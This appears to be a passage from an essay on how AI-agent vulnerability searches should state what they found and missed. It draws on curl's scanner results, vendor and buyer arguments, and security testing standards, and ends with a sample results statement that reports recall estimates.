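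A more serious flaw followed in October, when curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities in one release. One was rated high, which had happened only twice since 2021. The announcement, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), doesn't give the date that flaw entered the code, so it isn't enough evidence to count the flaw as a miss.

The number of remaining vulnerabilities also depends on what a project calls a vulnerability. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that curl's team assessed all 45 reports that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent in November, accepted five as vulnerabilities, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Curl has been raising its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of those 36 might have counted a year earlier. A claim that no vulnerabilities remain therefore needs to include a definition of "vulnerability".

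### How much a search should promise

Some vendors market their products as covering more than a model with a prompt would. Ciccone, who works for XBOW, a company that sells AI penetration testing, argues in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* (2026) that models stop searching too soon and may do so after one promising result. XBOW instead runs many short-lived agents under coordinators, which track the places an attacker could reach and allocate effort among them.

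This sensible design addresses several of the problems with single long runs, but the coordinators can only assign places they know about. Ciccone also suggests that a human penetration test provides confidence that testers have explored a system thoroughly. This is too generous, because human testers also run out of time and rarely measure their recall.

In *More Vulnerabilities, Not More Security*, Chu, head of research at the security company Cogent, argues that buyers should ask providers for evidence of what they searched, how they validated and filtered the findings, and what the system missed in controlled tests. Chu doesn't expect providers to list every missed flaw, which nobody could do for real software.

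Stenberg's approach is closer to a third view, that finding many flaws cheaply is reason enough to search. He treats scanning as one of many precautions and hopes to see curl scanned "over and over until they truly stop finding new problems". One example of the potential benefit comes from Palo Alto Networks, which told Axios that it had found 75 bugs using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual five to ten a month.

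That argument is convincing for a maintainer, since fixing 75 bugs improves the software however many remain. It doesn't help a hospital decide whether to trust the software with patient records, because the hospital is exposed to the flaws the search missed. Chu's standard is better whenever somebody else will rely on the result.

### What testing standards require

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008) warns that testing doesn't provide a comprehensive evaluation of an organisation's security. Tests often have a narrow scope because testers have limited time, whereas attackers can take as long as they need. The guide recommends combining tests with other methods, such as reviews of documents and settings. Its template for agreeing the rules of a test includes sections on scope and on assumptions and limitations.

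PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, requires penetration tests at least once a year and after significant changes. The tests must cover the entire perimeter of the systems that handle card data, as well as critical systems, but testers aren't required to find every flaw in those systems.

Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, evaluators look for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them, assuming an attacker with a stated level of skill, time and equipment. A product can pass with known weaknesses if only a more capable attacker could exploit them.

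The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will bar manufacturers from selling products with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities. They can comply without showing that no others exist, although the act also requires regular testing. None of these four documents requires testers to measure recall, the share of existing flaws that a test finds. A report could therefore follow all four without giving readers any estimate of it.

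### A model statement of results

The curl log is a good example of how to report a search. It identifies the exact code, records where the search found nothing, and separates confirmed findings from uncertain ones. Its weakest point is the use of the word "clean" instead of a statement such as "one review found no flaw here", which would have remained true after the later discoveries.

A statement for the dental site might read:

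> The search does not show that version 4.3 of the website is free of vulnerabilities, and the number remaining is unknown. From 2 to 13 November 2026, the testers searched version 4.2 on a private copy with 400 invented patients and 3,000 invented bills. They did not test the payment provider, the mobile app or the server's operating system. Twenty agents, searching independently with the same model, prompt, tools and two-hour budget, found a missing ownership check on bills and a weak password reset, which together let a patient take over the manager's account. The testers reproduced both flaws, and three other reports still await review. After the developers fixed both flaws in version 4.3, the testers requested every bill from every patient's account through the bill page and the print link. The site refused every request for another patient's bill, but the testers did not check other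 routes or combinations of options. They also planned 32 further runs on version 4.3, of which two lost their connection and were excluded, and the other 30 found nothing new. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such run finds something is about 10%. In a separate trial on unfamiliar software, one run with this set-up found 14 of 20 planted permission flaws, so its true recall for flaws like these could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The testers did not measure recall for other kinds of flaw. No agent tested attacks that depend on two requests arriving at the same moment, and few tried chains of more than three steps. A different model, a longer search or a skilled person might find flaws that these runs could not, and the results do not apply to later versions.
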